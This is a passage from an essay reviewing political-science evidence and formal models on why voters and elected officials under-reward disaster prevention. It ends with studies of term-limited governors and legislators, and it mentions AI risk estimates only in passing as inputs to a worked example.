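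Personal experience of disasters made no detectable difference to how people divided the money. This was true both of people affected in the past ten years and of people in counties with high recorded damage or injuries. Gilens and colleagues found that people who had experienced a disaster wanted somewhat more spending on both relief and prevention, but were no more likely to put prevention first. Disasters may still change opinion, because both teams compared people who had suffered a disaster with people who hadn't, which would miss the effect of a disaster like Katrina that the whole country watched on television.

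### How far to trust the answers

Gilens and colleagues told respondents that prevention means the government "spends ahead to prevent a future disaster". Taken literally, this offers a choice between no disaster and a disaster followed by help. It assumes that prevention works, which real voters often can't tell. Bechtel and Mannino used the more modest phrase "preparing for disasters", and preparedness received less support. Their question also differed in other ways, but the wording may explain a good part of the difference in results.

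People can also support prevention in a survey without paying the tax for it. Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would save $20 million in a flood that came about once in ten years. On a 100-point scale, average support was about 63 when the dam cost $14 million and 68 when it cost $2 million. A sevenfold difference in cost changed support by only about 5 points, which suggests that many people were approving of dams in general.

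The imaginary-governor experiment is limited in a different way, because respondents knew exactly what the governor had done about disasters and nothing about schools, crime or abortion. The researchers told a random half to imagine that they had voted for this governor before, as a stand-in for all other considerations, but a real voter has to weigh those considerations against a flood wall. The respondents also received no relief. The governor raised taxes to pay for relief, whereas a real flood victim gets a cheque, with much of the money coming from Washington. Healy and Malhotra found that payments to individuals were the only spending that clearly won votes. The experiment left such payments out, so it can't show that prevention would win more votes than they do.

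Both surveys used quota samples rather than random ones. Gilens and colleagues drew theirs from an online panel, dropped people who rushed or failed attention checks, and weighted the rest by age, education, income and party. People who join a panel and read the questions carefully may also be keener on planning ahead, and weighting can't fully correct for such differences. But the sample would have to be badly skewed to turn a minority view into a lead of 69% to 20%. The experiments compare answers within one sample, so they depend less on who was in it.

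Ballot measures avoid several of these problems because voters decide whether to spend real money. Gilens and colleagues found 12 statewide measures on natural disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Legislatures referred 11 of them to voters at general elections, and nine of those (82%) passed, compared with 75% of all 1,895 such proposals between 1990 and 2016. In 2019, for instance, 78% of Texan voters approved using about $800 million of the state's reserves for flood protection. Pollsters surveyed only one of the contests, the 2006 vote on California's flood bonds. Two weeks before the vote, about 60% of likely voters with an opinion supported the bonds, and 64% then voted for them.

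With only eleven measures, nine successes are consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 48% to 98%. Two of the successes, in Missouri and Louisiana, let the state draw on reserve funds in emergencies, which looks more like paying for relief than for prevention. Legislatures may also hold these votes when they expect to win, for instance just after a disaster.

Voters can also read the policy on the ballot in a referendum, whereas in an ordinary election they have to find out for themselves what the incumbent did about floods. The same person can approve a flood bond and re-elect a legislator who opposed it, yet Georgia Tech presents the referendums as confirmation that Americans vote for candidates who favour prevention.

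Even allowing for these caveats, Americans do not seem indifferent to prevention, but there is much weaker evidence that they would reward a real incumbent for it.

### How voters can want prevention and not reward it

The survey and election results can both be right if few voters learn about prevention spending. Suppose a governor does gain 9.9 points among voters who learn of her spending, as everyone in the experiment did. If only 1% of voters learn of it, she gains about 0.1 points overall. That is consistent with Healy and Malhotra's null result, whose range allowed a gain of up to about 0.12 points when preparedness spending rose from $1 to $10 a head. If real voters respond only a fifth as strongly as survey respondents, about 6% could learn of the spending and the gain would still fall within that range. These comparisons are rough, since saying you will definitely vote for someone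 is not the same as voting for them, but inattention alone could plausibly account for the difference.

Voters who notice prevention may still base their vote on something else. Prevention has low salience if it matters less to them than taxes or party loyalty, and it can't affect their choice if they think both candidates would do about the same. In that case, telling them more about levees wouldn't change their vote.

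When a disaster draws attention to preparedness, it seems to affect some votes. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Kevin Arceneaux and Robert Stein on a large American city that flooded badly shortly before a mayoral election. Most people surveyed thought government policy had left their neighbourhood better or worse prepared, and these opinions were associated with opposition to the mayor. In Brazil, Cavalcanti found that voters rewarded the president's party for preparedness spending after a drought, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than for relief. Preparedness may therefore bring little electoral reward, rather than none.

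Another possibility is that voters know about the effort but doubt the result. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, tested this in a part of southern Malawi that floods almost every year. In 2018 he showed 810 villagers six pairs of imaginary parliamentary candidates and asked them to choose one from each. He described effort and results separately, so one candidate might have worked hard on a disaster plan that failed to limit the damage, while the other had done little but had a good plan in place when the flood came.

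The villagers gave candidates more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts. But candidates whose plan had limited the damage won about as much support as candidates who gave the village relief funds. Hartmann concludes that voters value effective preparedness but expect most preparedness to be ineffective. The comparison is imperfect because it sets an outcome, limited damage, against an action, giving money. In real elections, voters also rarely know for certain that a plan worked.

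People may also distrust the politician who asks for the money. In *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), Andrews, Delton and Kline had players contribute money to prevent a simulated disaster. Only the leader knew how much prevention cost, and could exaggerate it. In some games the leader profited if the others paid too much, which gave them a sensible reason to hold back. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* reports that players in those games trusted the leader less and contributed less. The players were students in a laboratory, but they were handling real money.

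Gilens and colleagues found less evidence of such suspicion. Respondents rated one of their arguments for relief, that prevention money is easier to misspend, as only between a fair and a good reason. The two findings are compatible, because someone can favour prevention in general and still refuse when a particular leader who stands to gain says what it will cost.

That refusal may also depend on party. Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community* found that 63% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats had confidence in the federal government's preparedness for disasters. A Democrat in that poll could want a lot of prevention but see no point in giving this government the money for it.

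### What legislators think voters want

Officials respond to the reward they expect, which may differ from the one they would get. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed the American public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and the legislators were open to spending more on preparedness. According to Gilens and colleagues, people who had seen figures for their own state wanted about six times its current spending on both preparedness and relief.

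Gilens and colleagues also cite Anderson and colleagues' study as showing that legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than about preparedness. Anderson and colleagues instead emphasise that legislators report being less responsive to attentive voters' preferences on preparedness than on relief.

A legislator who has misjudged public opinion may change course when she sees a poll. But one who already knows that voters like prevention, and expects them to forget it by election day, would learn nothing new from the poll. Healy and Malhotra's evidence largely supports that expectation. A study by Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, cited by Gilens and colleagues, found that Canadian local politicians who think voters look beyond the short term are more supportive of long-term investment. But politicians who already like such investment may also prefer to think that voters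 agree with them.

Officials' low expectations of credit can also be self-fulfilling. An official who expects no credit for a levee has little reason to publicise it. Few voters then hear about it, the official gets no credit, and the next official expects none either. Neither official learns whether voters would have rewarded the levee if they had known about it.

### Publicity and information as a remedy

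Short, who co-wrote the 2021 and 2023 surveys, told Georgia Tech that officials are wrong to assume voters won't reward prevention. He said a backlash is unlikely if the project is bipartisan and not wasteful, and if officials explain what losses it would avoid. This is good advice if voters mainly lack information, and it is consistent with the popularity of Project Impact, which made preparedness a public event in participating towns. However, his evidence that voters reward prevention comes from survey questions about hypothetical governors.

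News coverage may also influence officials directly. In an experiment by Megan Mullin and Kathy Hansen that Gilens and colleagues describe, local officials were more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase if they learned that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. The newspaper covered a failure, though, and successful flood prevention is less newsworthy.

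The kind of information matters too. Voters who know that prevention saves money on average may still not know whether their local levee is needed or well built. Hartmann therefore doubts general messages like Bechtel and Mannino's would be enough in countries where the state is weak and corruption is common, and thinks people may need to see projects work. There is a hint of this in his experiment, where villagers who happened to see more candidates whose hard work had limited the damage gave more credit for effort on preparedness. He did not track whether such a change happens in real elections.

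Politicians can also make themselves easier to trust by committing to a specific plan for the money before they ask for it. Andrews gave UConn Today the example of a small-town mayor in Oklahoma who asked for disaster prevention funds with few details and was then able to embezzle $4 million. A binding plan would let voters check what they were paying for. Bussell (2025) argues in *Shocks and Politics* that governments prepare for natural hazards when they have both motivated leaders and a capable state. Publicity can help motivate leaders, but neither it nor a binding plan would supply the engineers and administrators a capable state needs.

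Rewarding prevention spending may also motivate leaders to do the wrong things. The respondents who rewarded the imaginary governor did so because she spent more, as they weren't told whether the spending reduced any damage. *Preferences for Prevention* (2022), by Talbot Andrews and John Barry Ryan, describes a related bias, in which people assume that expensive disasters must have expensive solutions. A governor may therefore get more credit for an expensive project than for a cheap one that protects people equally well. To correct this, voters would need to know how much damage each project prevented, which is much harder to publicise than how much it cost.

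## How rational voters can end up with too little prevention

Elections can produce too little prevention even when every voter reasons well, so publicity and education might not be enough to solve the problem. Political scientists have shown this with formal models, in which they specify mathematically what officials and voters want and what each can see, then derive what each will do. Such a model can show which conditions would lead a government to neglect a danger, but it can't prove that a real government does so.

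The evidence that people are foolish about the future is mixed, so it is useful to have an explanation that doesn't depend on foolish voters. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Gattig and Hendrickx, who found that people discount uncertain future consequences much less when thinking about environmental policy than about their own money.

### An official whose choices voters can't see

Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, model an official who wants to keep her job. Events happen in this order:

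1. The official either prepares for a possible crisis or works on something that benefits voters if no crisis comes. Voters don't know how able she is, and they can't see what she chose.
2. The crisis happens or it doesn't.
3. Voters see how things turned out, judge her ability from that, and decide whether to keep her.

Voters can judge a politician's ability from results. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all mayors are able, and that a mayor who works on her city's roads improves them 80% of the time if she is able and 40% of the time if she isn't. If the roads improve, voters should put the chance that she is able at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two in three. If they don't, the chance is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or one in four. An unknown challenger has a one-in-two chance of being able, so sensible voters keep the mayor if the roads improved and replace her if they didn't.

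Suppose one mayor spends her term on flood defences instead. No flood comes, the roads stay bad, and voters replace her. Their decision is reasonable, because most mayors who leave bad roads behind are less able.

Voters could assume that a mayor who neglected the roads had been busy with flood defences, and forgive her. But then a mayor who quietly fixed the roads instead would look exceptionally able and win easily. Mayors would go back to fixing roads, and voters would be wrong to keep forgiving those who hadn't.

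Voters are better off if the official prepares for a crisis that could be catastrophic. But Fox and Van Weelden show that she won't prepare if the crisis is rare enough, because she wants to stay in office and voters can't see what she did.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Fox and Van Weelden's paper. Suppose an official has time for either prevention or a visible project, such as a new road.

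The crisis has a 1% chance of happening in any one term, and prevention would avert 800 units of loss, so prevention is worth 8 units to voters on average. The project is worth 2 units in a term without a crisis. Prevention is therefore worth about four times as much to voters as the project.

The project raises the official's expected chance of re-election more than prevention does. It adds 10 percentage points in an ordinary term, and 99% of terms are ordinary, so the expected gain is 9.9 points. Prevention helps her only if the crisis comes, which happens in 1% of terms. At most, it then turns certain defeat into certain victory, a gain of 100 points, so the expected gain is at most 1 point.

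If p is the chance of a crisis, she prefers prevention only when

p × 1.00 > (1 − p) × 0.10, which means p > 0.10/(0.10 + 1.00), or about 9%.

With four-year terms, that is one crisis about every 42 years. Her calculation does not include the 800 units of loss. The table shows what happens when the crisis becomes rarer and proportionately worse.

| Chance of crisis per term | Loss averted | Value of prevention to voters | Official's expected gain from prevention | Official's expected gain from the project |
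|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 10 points | 9 points |
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 1 point | 9.9 points |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1 points | 9.99 points |

Prevention is worth the same to voters in every row, but the official's incentive to provide it falls tenfold from each row to the next. Losing office is the worst penalty an election can impose on her, however many people the crisis harms.

With 800 units at stake, voters are better off with prevention whenever the chance of a crisis is above about 0.25%. When the chance is between 0.25% and 9%, the official neglects a danger that voters would want her to deal with. If the loss rises to 8,000 units, the voters' threshold falls to 0.025% while hers stays at 9%. A larger possible loss therefore widens the range of probabilities in which elections give the wrong incentive.

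The 9% threshold depends on the numbers in this example. If the project added only 1 point to the official's chance of re-election, the threshold would be about 1%. If prevention improved her chance in a crisis by 50 points instead of 100, it would be about 17%. With the original numbers, Ord's and Hubinger's estimates of AI risk, roughly 0.4% and 4% a term, fall below the threshold, so she would not have enough electoral reason to act. Christiano's estimate of about 50% would give her enough reason, provided that voters could still remove her after an AI takeover.

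The same logic can also produce too much prevention. Suppose that a minor crisis has a 20% chance per term and would leave voters only 5 units worse off. Preventing it is worth 1 unit to them on average, less than the 1.6 they would get from the project. But if the crisis would cut the official's chance of re-election by 50 points, preventing it gains her 10 points on average, compared with 8 from the project, so she chooses prevention. An official who thinks only about re-election therefore neglects rare catastrophes and may do too much about common misfortunes that embarrass her.

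### Voters who distrust the spender

In Fox and Van Weelden's model, voters are unsure of the official's ability. Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) instead assumes that they are unsure of her motives. These voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend less on disaster prevention than would be good for voters. They still re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

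Suppose, for example, that 80 of every 100 governors are honest and the other 20 would steer levee contracts to their friends. Suppose also that 4 of the honest governors and 10 of the dishonest ones spend heavily on levees. Then 10 of the 14 heavy spenders (71%) are dishonest, compared with 10 of the 86 who spend little (12%). A new candidate has a 20% chance of being dishonest, so a voter who knows these proportions should keep a governor who spends little and replace one who spends heavily, even though she would like better levees.

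Honest governors expect voters to treat heavy spending as a bad sign, so they spend less, which is why few heavy spenders are honest. If all honest governors spent heavily, heavy spending would no longer be a bad sign. But no governor can change this alone, because voters judge her by what they expect of governors in general.

Gailmard and Patty argue that their model accounts for some of the main findings about voting and disasters. It does fit the election data, in which preparedness spending won no detectable reward from voters, but so does the simpler explanation that few voters hear about the spending. The two explanations differ on what should happen when voters do hear about it. The official should gain votes if voters were merely unaware of the spending, but lose votes if they distrust her.

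The evidence on whether distrust makes voters oppose prevention spending is mixed. The hypothetical governor who raised prevention spending gained support, which distrust would not predict, but the survey's wording gave respondents little reason to suspect that the money would be misspent. Players in Andrews, Delton and Kline's laboratory games did hold back when the leader could profit. Voters' approval of flood-control bonds also fits Gailmard and Patty's account reasonably well, since ballot measures usually specify what the money is for. Distrust therefore seems most likely to matter when an incumbent controls a large budget and voters can't tell how it is spent.

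The model's weakest assumption may be how much voters know. Many people don't know what their governor spends on levees, so they can't punish her for spending too little.

### Prevention for show

*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. The government can pay for measures that voters observe and that protect against one kind of attack, or for general counterterrorism work that voters don't observe. Airport guards, for example, protect against hijacking, and passengers see them. An agent inside a terrorist group may uncover plots of any kind, but voters don't know that she exists.

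Terrorists can respond to the guards by attacking trains. If they have ten equally good tactics and the government blocks one, they still have nine, whereas the agent's information may help against all ten. A government that cared only about security would account for this when dividing its money. One that also wants votes spends more on observable measures than is best for society, because voters can reward only what they observe.

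According to Bueno de Mesquita, the distortion is worse when terrorists have many tactics to choose from, when the government cares less about counterterrorism than voters do, or when it puts great weight on rent-seeking (using office for private gain). He suggests that voters could reduce the problem by making re-election more valuable to the government, for instance by demanding less of it in areas other than security. Voters seem unlikely to do this on purpose, because they would have to accept worse schools or roads in return for security work they never see.

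In Bueno de Mesquita's model, electoral pressure should produce heavy spending on visible measures, such as American airport security after September 11, while less visible work may still get too few resources. That spending is therefore consistent with the claim that elections discourage prevention, and a large security budget is poor evidence that a government is providing enough protection.

Visible measures can even make people less safe. *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability* models a government, voters and a minority community who all want to prevent terrorism and all have the same information. When voters care more about terrorism, the government steps up the measures it controls directly. The minority community then cooperates less, and security may fall. The government would do better if it could promise restraint beforehand, but voters' demands for success make such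 a promise hard to keep.

Both papers are about human opponents, who can adapt by choosing undefended targets. Floods can't, so visible flood defences are less likely to be wasted. They can still get too much money if the alternative is something dull and hidden, such as maintaining pumps.

### Reasons not to pay attention

The models so far assume that voters know a good deal, but real voters may have little reason to learn it. Suppose electing the better governor is worth $1,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. Studying the candidates' records on flood control then has an expected benefit to her of a tenth of a cent. Economists call it rational ignorance when voters stay uninformed because learning about the candidates would take more time and effort than the expected benefit justifies.

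Ilya Somin, a legal scholar quoted in *The Politics Of Disaster* (Appel, 2011), argues that rationally ignorant voters reward disaster relief too much and prevention too little. He thinks they also give politicians too little incentive to prepare for very rare and devastating disasters, such as Hurricane Katrina or the 2011 earthquake in Japan.

Rational ignorance doesn't by itself explain why voters reward relief more than prevention, since they have no more reason to study one than the other. They probably favour relief because they learn about it without trying. A flood victim doesn't have to research the cheque she receives, and Gilens and colleagues point out that relief follows an event already in the news.

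The theory also assumes that voters care only about themselves. If the better governor is worth $1,000 to each of ten million residents, a one-in-a-million chance of electing that governor is worth $10,000 to all of them combined. A voter who cares about her neighbours might reasonably spend an evening reading about levees to gain that chance. Many people do seem to care about others, because they vote even though a personal expected benefit of a tenth of a cent wouldn't justify the trouble. But the reading helps only if the voter can learn which candidate would protect her better, and an official's past work on prevention may leave little evidence of that.

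Officials have limited attention too. *Lack of preparation for rare events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2018) models people who can process only a finite amount of information and so can't prepare perfectly for every event. They divide their attention so that the loss from acting badly in an event, multiplied by the event's probability, is the same for every event. If normal conditions have a 99% chance and a crisis has a 1% chance, the loss from bad decisions is 99 times as large in the crisis as in normal times. If the crisis has a 0.1% chance, the loss is 999 times as large. People in this model know that they are unprepared, but they judge that their attention is more useful elsewhere.

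A country can be badly prepared for a rare event without having made a mistake, because a minister who studied every conceivable disaster would have no time left for hospitals. But Maćkowiak and Wiederholt find inefficiency when people have limited liability, meaning a cap on how much they can lose. The owners of a bank, for example, can lose what they invested but don't have to repay everyone whom the bank's failure harms. Limited liability leads people to prepare even less for rare events.

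An elected official is in a similar position. She bears a small part of a catastrophe as a resident of the country, but the most that voters can do to punish her is vote her out. That is why the official in the worked example treated a loss of 8,000 units no more seriously than a loss of 800.

### When success looks like a false alarm

Even attentive voters may struggle to tell a prevented disaster from one that was never going to happen. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls this *The Prophet's Paradox*: the more people believe a warning beforehand, the less credit they give it afterwards. People blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, but he would have received little credit for steering around it. If quarantines and local lockdowns stop a pandemic early, the people they inconvenienced may doubt there was ever a threat.

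Careful reasoning removes only part of this difficulty. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that a threat is real, and is sure that the government's measures would stop it. She expects a quiet year either way, so a quiet year gives her no evidence about whether the threat was real, and her estimate should stay at 50%. But if she thinks the measures had only a 50% chance of stopping a real threat, a quiet year should lower her estimate to about 33%. So a rational voter can become more sceptical of a threat after successful prevention, and the less she initially trusted the measures, the more sceptical she should become.

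Tabarrok gives the example of the ozone layer. A critic of one of his papers cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as an exaggeration, because the predicted disaster never came. It never came partly because of the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement to reduce the chemicals responsible. The example supports Tabarrok's claim about credit, but it also shows that governments sometimes act to prevent a disaster even when hardly anyone will later thank them for it.

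He also thinks that politicians' incentives shaped Britain's plans for a pandemic. The country's official Covid-19 inquiry found that planners had concentrated on dealing with the impact of a disease "rather than preventing its spread". Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when the pandemic began, said much the same in his testimony. We would expect this focus from officials whom voters reward for handling emergencies but not for avoiding them. But the planners may simply have believed that nobody could stop a respiratory virus.

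### Whether transparency would help

If the problem is that voters can't see prevention, an obvious remedy is to show it to them. How well this would work depends on what information voters lack.

| Model | What voters can't see | Likely effect of showing them more |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and Van Weelden | What the official worked on, and how able she is | They can stop mistaking time spent on prevention for low ability |
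| Gailmard and Patty | Her motives | Larger spending figures may increase suspicion, but proof of honest use could reduce it |
| Bueno de Mesquita | General security work | More publicity for measures that are already visible could draw still more money to them |

If voters knew that the mayor had been working on flood defences, they would not take the bad roads as a sign of low ability. They would still put the chance that she is able at one in two, the same as for a challenger, so she would no longer face certain defeat for protecting them.

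Governments can't easily do the same for counterterrorism, because publishing a list of the groups they had infiltrated would ruin the work. They could let a few outsiders, such as a committee of legislators, inspect the work, but voters would then have to trust those outsiders.

Openness can also encourage the wrong decisions. In *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012), an expert wants to look competent to her employer. If the employer will learn the outcome, the expert becomes more likely to choose the action that probably matches the facts. This can be harmful when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

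Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a hurricane will hit a town. Evacuating the town would cause 1 unit of harm, but would prevent 10 units if the hurricane hit. Evacuation therefore prevents 2 units of harm on average, which is more than it causes, so she should recommend it. But if she does, there is an 80% chance that no hurricane will come and she will look foolish. If she mainly wants people to think she is accurate, she will tell them to stay. The lower the probability of a disaster, the more often sensible precautions turn out to be unnecessary, so this problem is especially serious for rare catastrophes.

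*Costly transparency* also shows that people who already have strong expectations about the facts are never best off seeing both what the expert did and how it turned out. They should see only one, and if they benefit from learning the outcome, they do better without seeing the action. The case for openness in the 2015 model therefore doesn't apply to every official or every kind of decision. It is strongest when voters agree that the danger is real and need to know who worked on it. When voters think a warning is probably false, full openness may make officials afraid to act on it.

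*To Act or not to Act?* (2020) describes another way sensible voters can get a worse result. In its model, the incumbent may know more than voters do about whether a threat calls for action, and voters may punish her for action they later judge wasteful. If voters choose whoever seems likely to govern better in the future, a competent incumbent ignores her private information. Retrospective voting, which people often treat as a flaw, gives her a reason to use that information. Her policy serves voters' interests better when they judge her by what happened. For rare disasters, this still has the limitation in the worked example, since most terms end without the event that would show whether she was right.

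### Rivals and journalists

In a real election, voters can get information from sources other than the incumbent. Her opponent has a strong incentive to expose neglected levees, and a newspaper might investigate them.

A challenger has the same reason to allege neglect whether or not the levees are sound, so voters learn little from the accusation unless they can check it. The challenger could also promise to spend more, but once in office she would face the same incentives as the incumbent, and voters who can't see prevention won't know whether she kept her word. If she thinks a warning will seem alarmist, she may instead attack the incumbent for wasting money on a flood that never came.

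Independent experts could settle some of these disputes. *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, a post on a statistics blog, suggests that the politics of preparedness may suffer because the field has no generally recognised experts. Tali Mendelberg, one of Gilens's co-authors, replied that such experts exist and that FEMA may be the best known. FEMA has extensive expertise in disasters, but its head answers to the president, so the agency is poorly placed to judge the president's record.

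Expert warnings can also achieve little even when they are public and credible, like those about California's levees before Hurricane Katrina. Exposing a problem probably works better when anyone can photograph it, like a cracked levee, than when the problem is a failure to plan for something that has never happened.

### Parties that outlive their leaders

A party has more to lose than any one official because it expects to contest many elections. Suppose a catastrophe would keep the official's party out of office for three terms, and she minds each lost term as much as her own defeat. Prevention could then gain up to 300 points in a crisis, and the threshold in the worked example would fall from 9% to 0.10/(0.10 + 3.00), or about 3%.

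Durable protection also helps. A levee that lasts 48 years covers twelve terms, and at 1 point a term it brings the party about 12 points of expected electoral benefit, compared with 9.9 from the visible project. But the party benefits only if it holds office when the flood comes. If it governs half the time, the expected benefit falls to about 6 points, which is less than the visible project brings.

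Parties therefore weaken the argument but do not defeat it, at least with these numbers. They would weaken it more if voters remembered for decades which party had built the levee. In Germany, though, voters' gratitude for very generous flood relief faded within seven years. A party also acts through leaders who may retire long before it benefits, and it may have trouble getting them to give up votes now to improve its prospects in 2060.

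### Officials who care about the public

The official in the worked example cares only about re-election, unlike most real politicians. Suppose instead that she also cares about voters' welfare, and would give up at most N units of benefit to voters in exchange for a certain second term. Prevention is then worth 8 + 0.01N to her, and the project is worth 1.98 + 0.099N. She chooses prevention if N is less than about 68, which is the benefit voters would get from about 34 visible projects.

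If the crisis is ten times rarer and ten times worse, that limit falls only slightly, to about 61. Her electoral incentive to prevent the crisis is a tenth as strong, but her concern for the public makes up for nearly all of the difference because it grows with the number of people at risk. So the prediction that governments will most neglect the worst disasters depends heavily on the assumption that officials care very little about anything except their jobs.

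Even an honest official may spend too little on prevention if voters can't tell that she is honest. In the example of the honest and dishonest governors, an honest governor who spends heavily on levees looks corrupt and probably loses re-election. She may reasonably decide to spend less and stay in office, especially if she thinks her replacement would be worse. An official in her last permitted term no longer has to make that compromise, so her conduct gives some indication of how much elections discourage prevention.

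## What politicians do when they cannot run again

Term limits let researchers test premise 3, that officials respond to electoral reward. A limit takes away an official's chance of re-election but leaves her in office with the same powers. If she then behaves differently, she had probably been working partly for votes. Here, "lame duck" means an official whom the law bars from running again for the same office, and the term covers her whole last term in office. In *Term Limits*, Fowler (2024) notes that limits in the United States apply to the president, the governors of 36 states and the legislators of 15.

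If the official in the worked example could not run again, she would choose prevention over the road if she cared at all about voters. So if elections discourage prevention, officials who cannot run again should do more of it. But some officials may work hard only to keep their jobs, and they would do less of everything in their last term.

A simple comparison of lame ducks with other officials can mislead, because most lame ducks have already survived a re-election campaign. Suppose voters remove the lazier half of governors after one term. The rest might work less hard in their second term and still do better than the average newcomer, partly because they have had four years of practice. A researcher who compared them with newcomers would wrongly conclude that losing the chance of re-election did no harm.

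### Governors' taxes and spending

In *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, Besley and Case (1995) studied American governors from 1950 to 1986. They found that state income fell when a governor could not run again, and that taxes and spending changed if that governor was a Democrat. Across both parties, lame ducks taxed and spent more per person. But when Besley and Case repeated the analysis in 2003 with data up to the mid-1990s, the effect had gradually disappeared. They suspected they had left out something important.

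Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose think the missing factor was how many terms the limit allowed (*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, 2011). In the 1950s most lame-duck governors were in their first term, because their states allowed only one term at a time. Most of these states later allowed two, so lame ducks were increasingly governors whom voters had already re-elected.

Fourteen states made this change between 1965 and 1992, and Alt and colleagues used it to separate two effects. First-term governors could not run again under the old rule but could under the new one. Both groups had won one election for governor, so a difference in their performance should come from the accountability effect. Second-term governors under the new rule could not run again either, but they had won re-election and gained experience. Comparing them with first-term governors under the old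 rule measures what Alt and colleagues call competence, which combines the selection effect with learning on the job.

The data cover 1950 to 2000, and the estimates adjust for party control, national events, each state's trend and lasting differences between states. The table compares each group with first-term governors who could not run again.

| Outcome | First term, could run again (accountability) | Second term, could not run again (competence) |
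|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | 4.7% lower | 4.0% lower |
| State taxes per person | 3.8% lower | 3.0% lower |
| Interest rate on state debt | 0.058 points lower | 0.068 points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for growth in the last column. The table also shows why the effect in Besley and Case's data faded. Under a two-term limit, a lame duck spends only about 0.7% more per person than a first-term governor, because her greater competence nearly offsets her weaker incentive.

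The method assumes that the two rules attract equally good candidates. If able people are more willing to run when they can serve two terms, part of the measured effect comes from better candidates. Alt and colleagues found that governors elected under the new rule averaged just under two more years of political experience, a difference that was not statistically significant. States might also have changed the rule to keep a popular governor. Leaving out the governors in office when the rule changed made most of the estimates larger.

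These results support premise 3 but provide little evidence about prevention. Alt and colleagues treat low taxes and spending as good performance, partly because voters punish governors for raising them. By that standard, spending on levees counts as bad performance. Lame ducks' extra spending might even have included more prevention, but nobody can tell from the totals. Economic growth is a better measure of voters' welfare, but a levee adds little to growth in a term without a flood.

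### How many governors elections change

An average effect could come from many governors working slightly harder or from a few working much harder. *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability* (Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu, 2019) estimated how many governors change their behaviour. In its model, "good" governors always work hard and "bad" ones do so only for a reward such as another term. Voters can't see effort, only its results, which also depend on luck. The researchers fitted this model to the approval ratings of governors in states with a two-term limit.

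They estimate that 52% of governors are good. The prospect of a second term leads 27% of the bad ones, or about 13% of all governors, to work hard in their first. The remaining bad governors, 35% of all governors, make little effort whether or not they can run again. So premise 3 holds on these estimates, but elections change the effort of only about 13% of governors. Allowing a second term raises voters' welfare by 4.2% compared with a one-term limit. About two-thirds of that gain comes from the extra effort, and the rest comes from voters keeping good governors.

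Aruoba and colleagues also show how a simple comparison can hide these effects. First-term governors' approval ratings were only 0.7 points higher than lame ducks', well within the margin of error. Among governors who went on to win re-election, first-term ratings were 5.8 points higher than second-term ones in the monthly data. That gap probably exaggerates the loss of effort, because governors who win re-election have often been lucky in their first term, and their ratings would tend to fall even if they worked just as hard in their second.

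In the same model, if voters could observe effort perfectly, 42% of bad governors would work hard in their first term instead of 27%, but voters' welfare would rise by only 0.5%. Governors would still win or lose many elections for reasons unrelated to their work, so working hard would still do little to help them keep the job. Such transparency might do more for disaster prevention, because approval ratings already reflect the results of ordinary work but barely reflect the prevention of a flood.

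### A policy that few people vote on

Evidence about taxes may not carry over to prevention, because most people do not choose a governor by her record on prevention. Environmental policy is a closer comparison. List and Sturm, in *How Elections Matter* (2006), assume that most voters care about taxes and public spending, while a small group votes on the environment alone. A governor with no interest in wildlife may still fund parks to win that group's votes, then stop when she can't run again. In a state where opponents of environmental policy outnumber its supporters, a governor who privately likes parks may hold back until her last term. Both should happen mainly when elections are close enough for a few votes to matter.

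List and Sturm tested this in 48 states from 1970 to 2000, using state spending on wildlife, forests, parks and other natural resources. This spending averaged $27 per person a year in early-1980s dollars, less than 2% of state spending. Their "green" states were the eight with the highest share of residents in Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation. Vermont had the highest share, at only about 2%.

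| | Green states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Change in environmental spending under a lame duck | −6.3% | +4.1% |
| The same change where elections were very close | −20% | +9.2% |

The difference between lame ducks and other governors disappeared among those who had won about 65% of the vote in green states, or 70% elsewhere. With that much support, governors who could run again could ignore the environmental vote and still expect to win.

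Selection can't easily explain this pattern. Voters in green states are more likely to re-elect governors who favour environmental spending, so second-term governors there should favour it more than average. They still spent less, so the estimate may understate the effect of losing the re-election motive.

The result for green states, however, comes from only a few of the 48 states. List and Sturm classify Vermont, New Hampshire, Connecticut and Massachusetts as green states without term limits. The estimate therefore depends on lame ducks in four other states, two of which, California and Colorado, adopted limits only in 1990 and so had them for only the last third of the period.

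If the finding is right, officials respond to electoral reward even on subjects that most voters ignore, as long as a small group follows them. That group could be people who live on a flood plain, or people who vote on AI safety alone. But electoral reward can also discourage protection. A governor may neglect flood prevention because the only people who follow the subject are developers who want to build on the flood plain.

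### The same legislators before and after

In a study that Fowler summarises, Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall examined about 6,200 state legislators in 14 states with limits of three terms or more. They compared each legislator's last term with the same legislator's earlier terms. To account for changes that affected the whole legislature, they used colleagues who could still run again as a comparison group.

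In their last term, legislators did less visible work:

- They missed about 12.7% of recorded votes, compared with about 10% otherwise.
- They sponsored about 1.6 fewer bills, from an average of 27.
- Their committee work fell by about 8%, on a scale that gives more points to chairs than to ordinary members.

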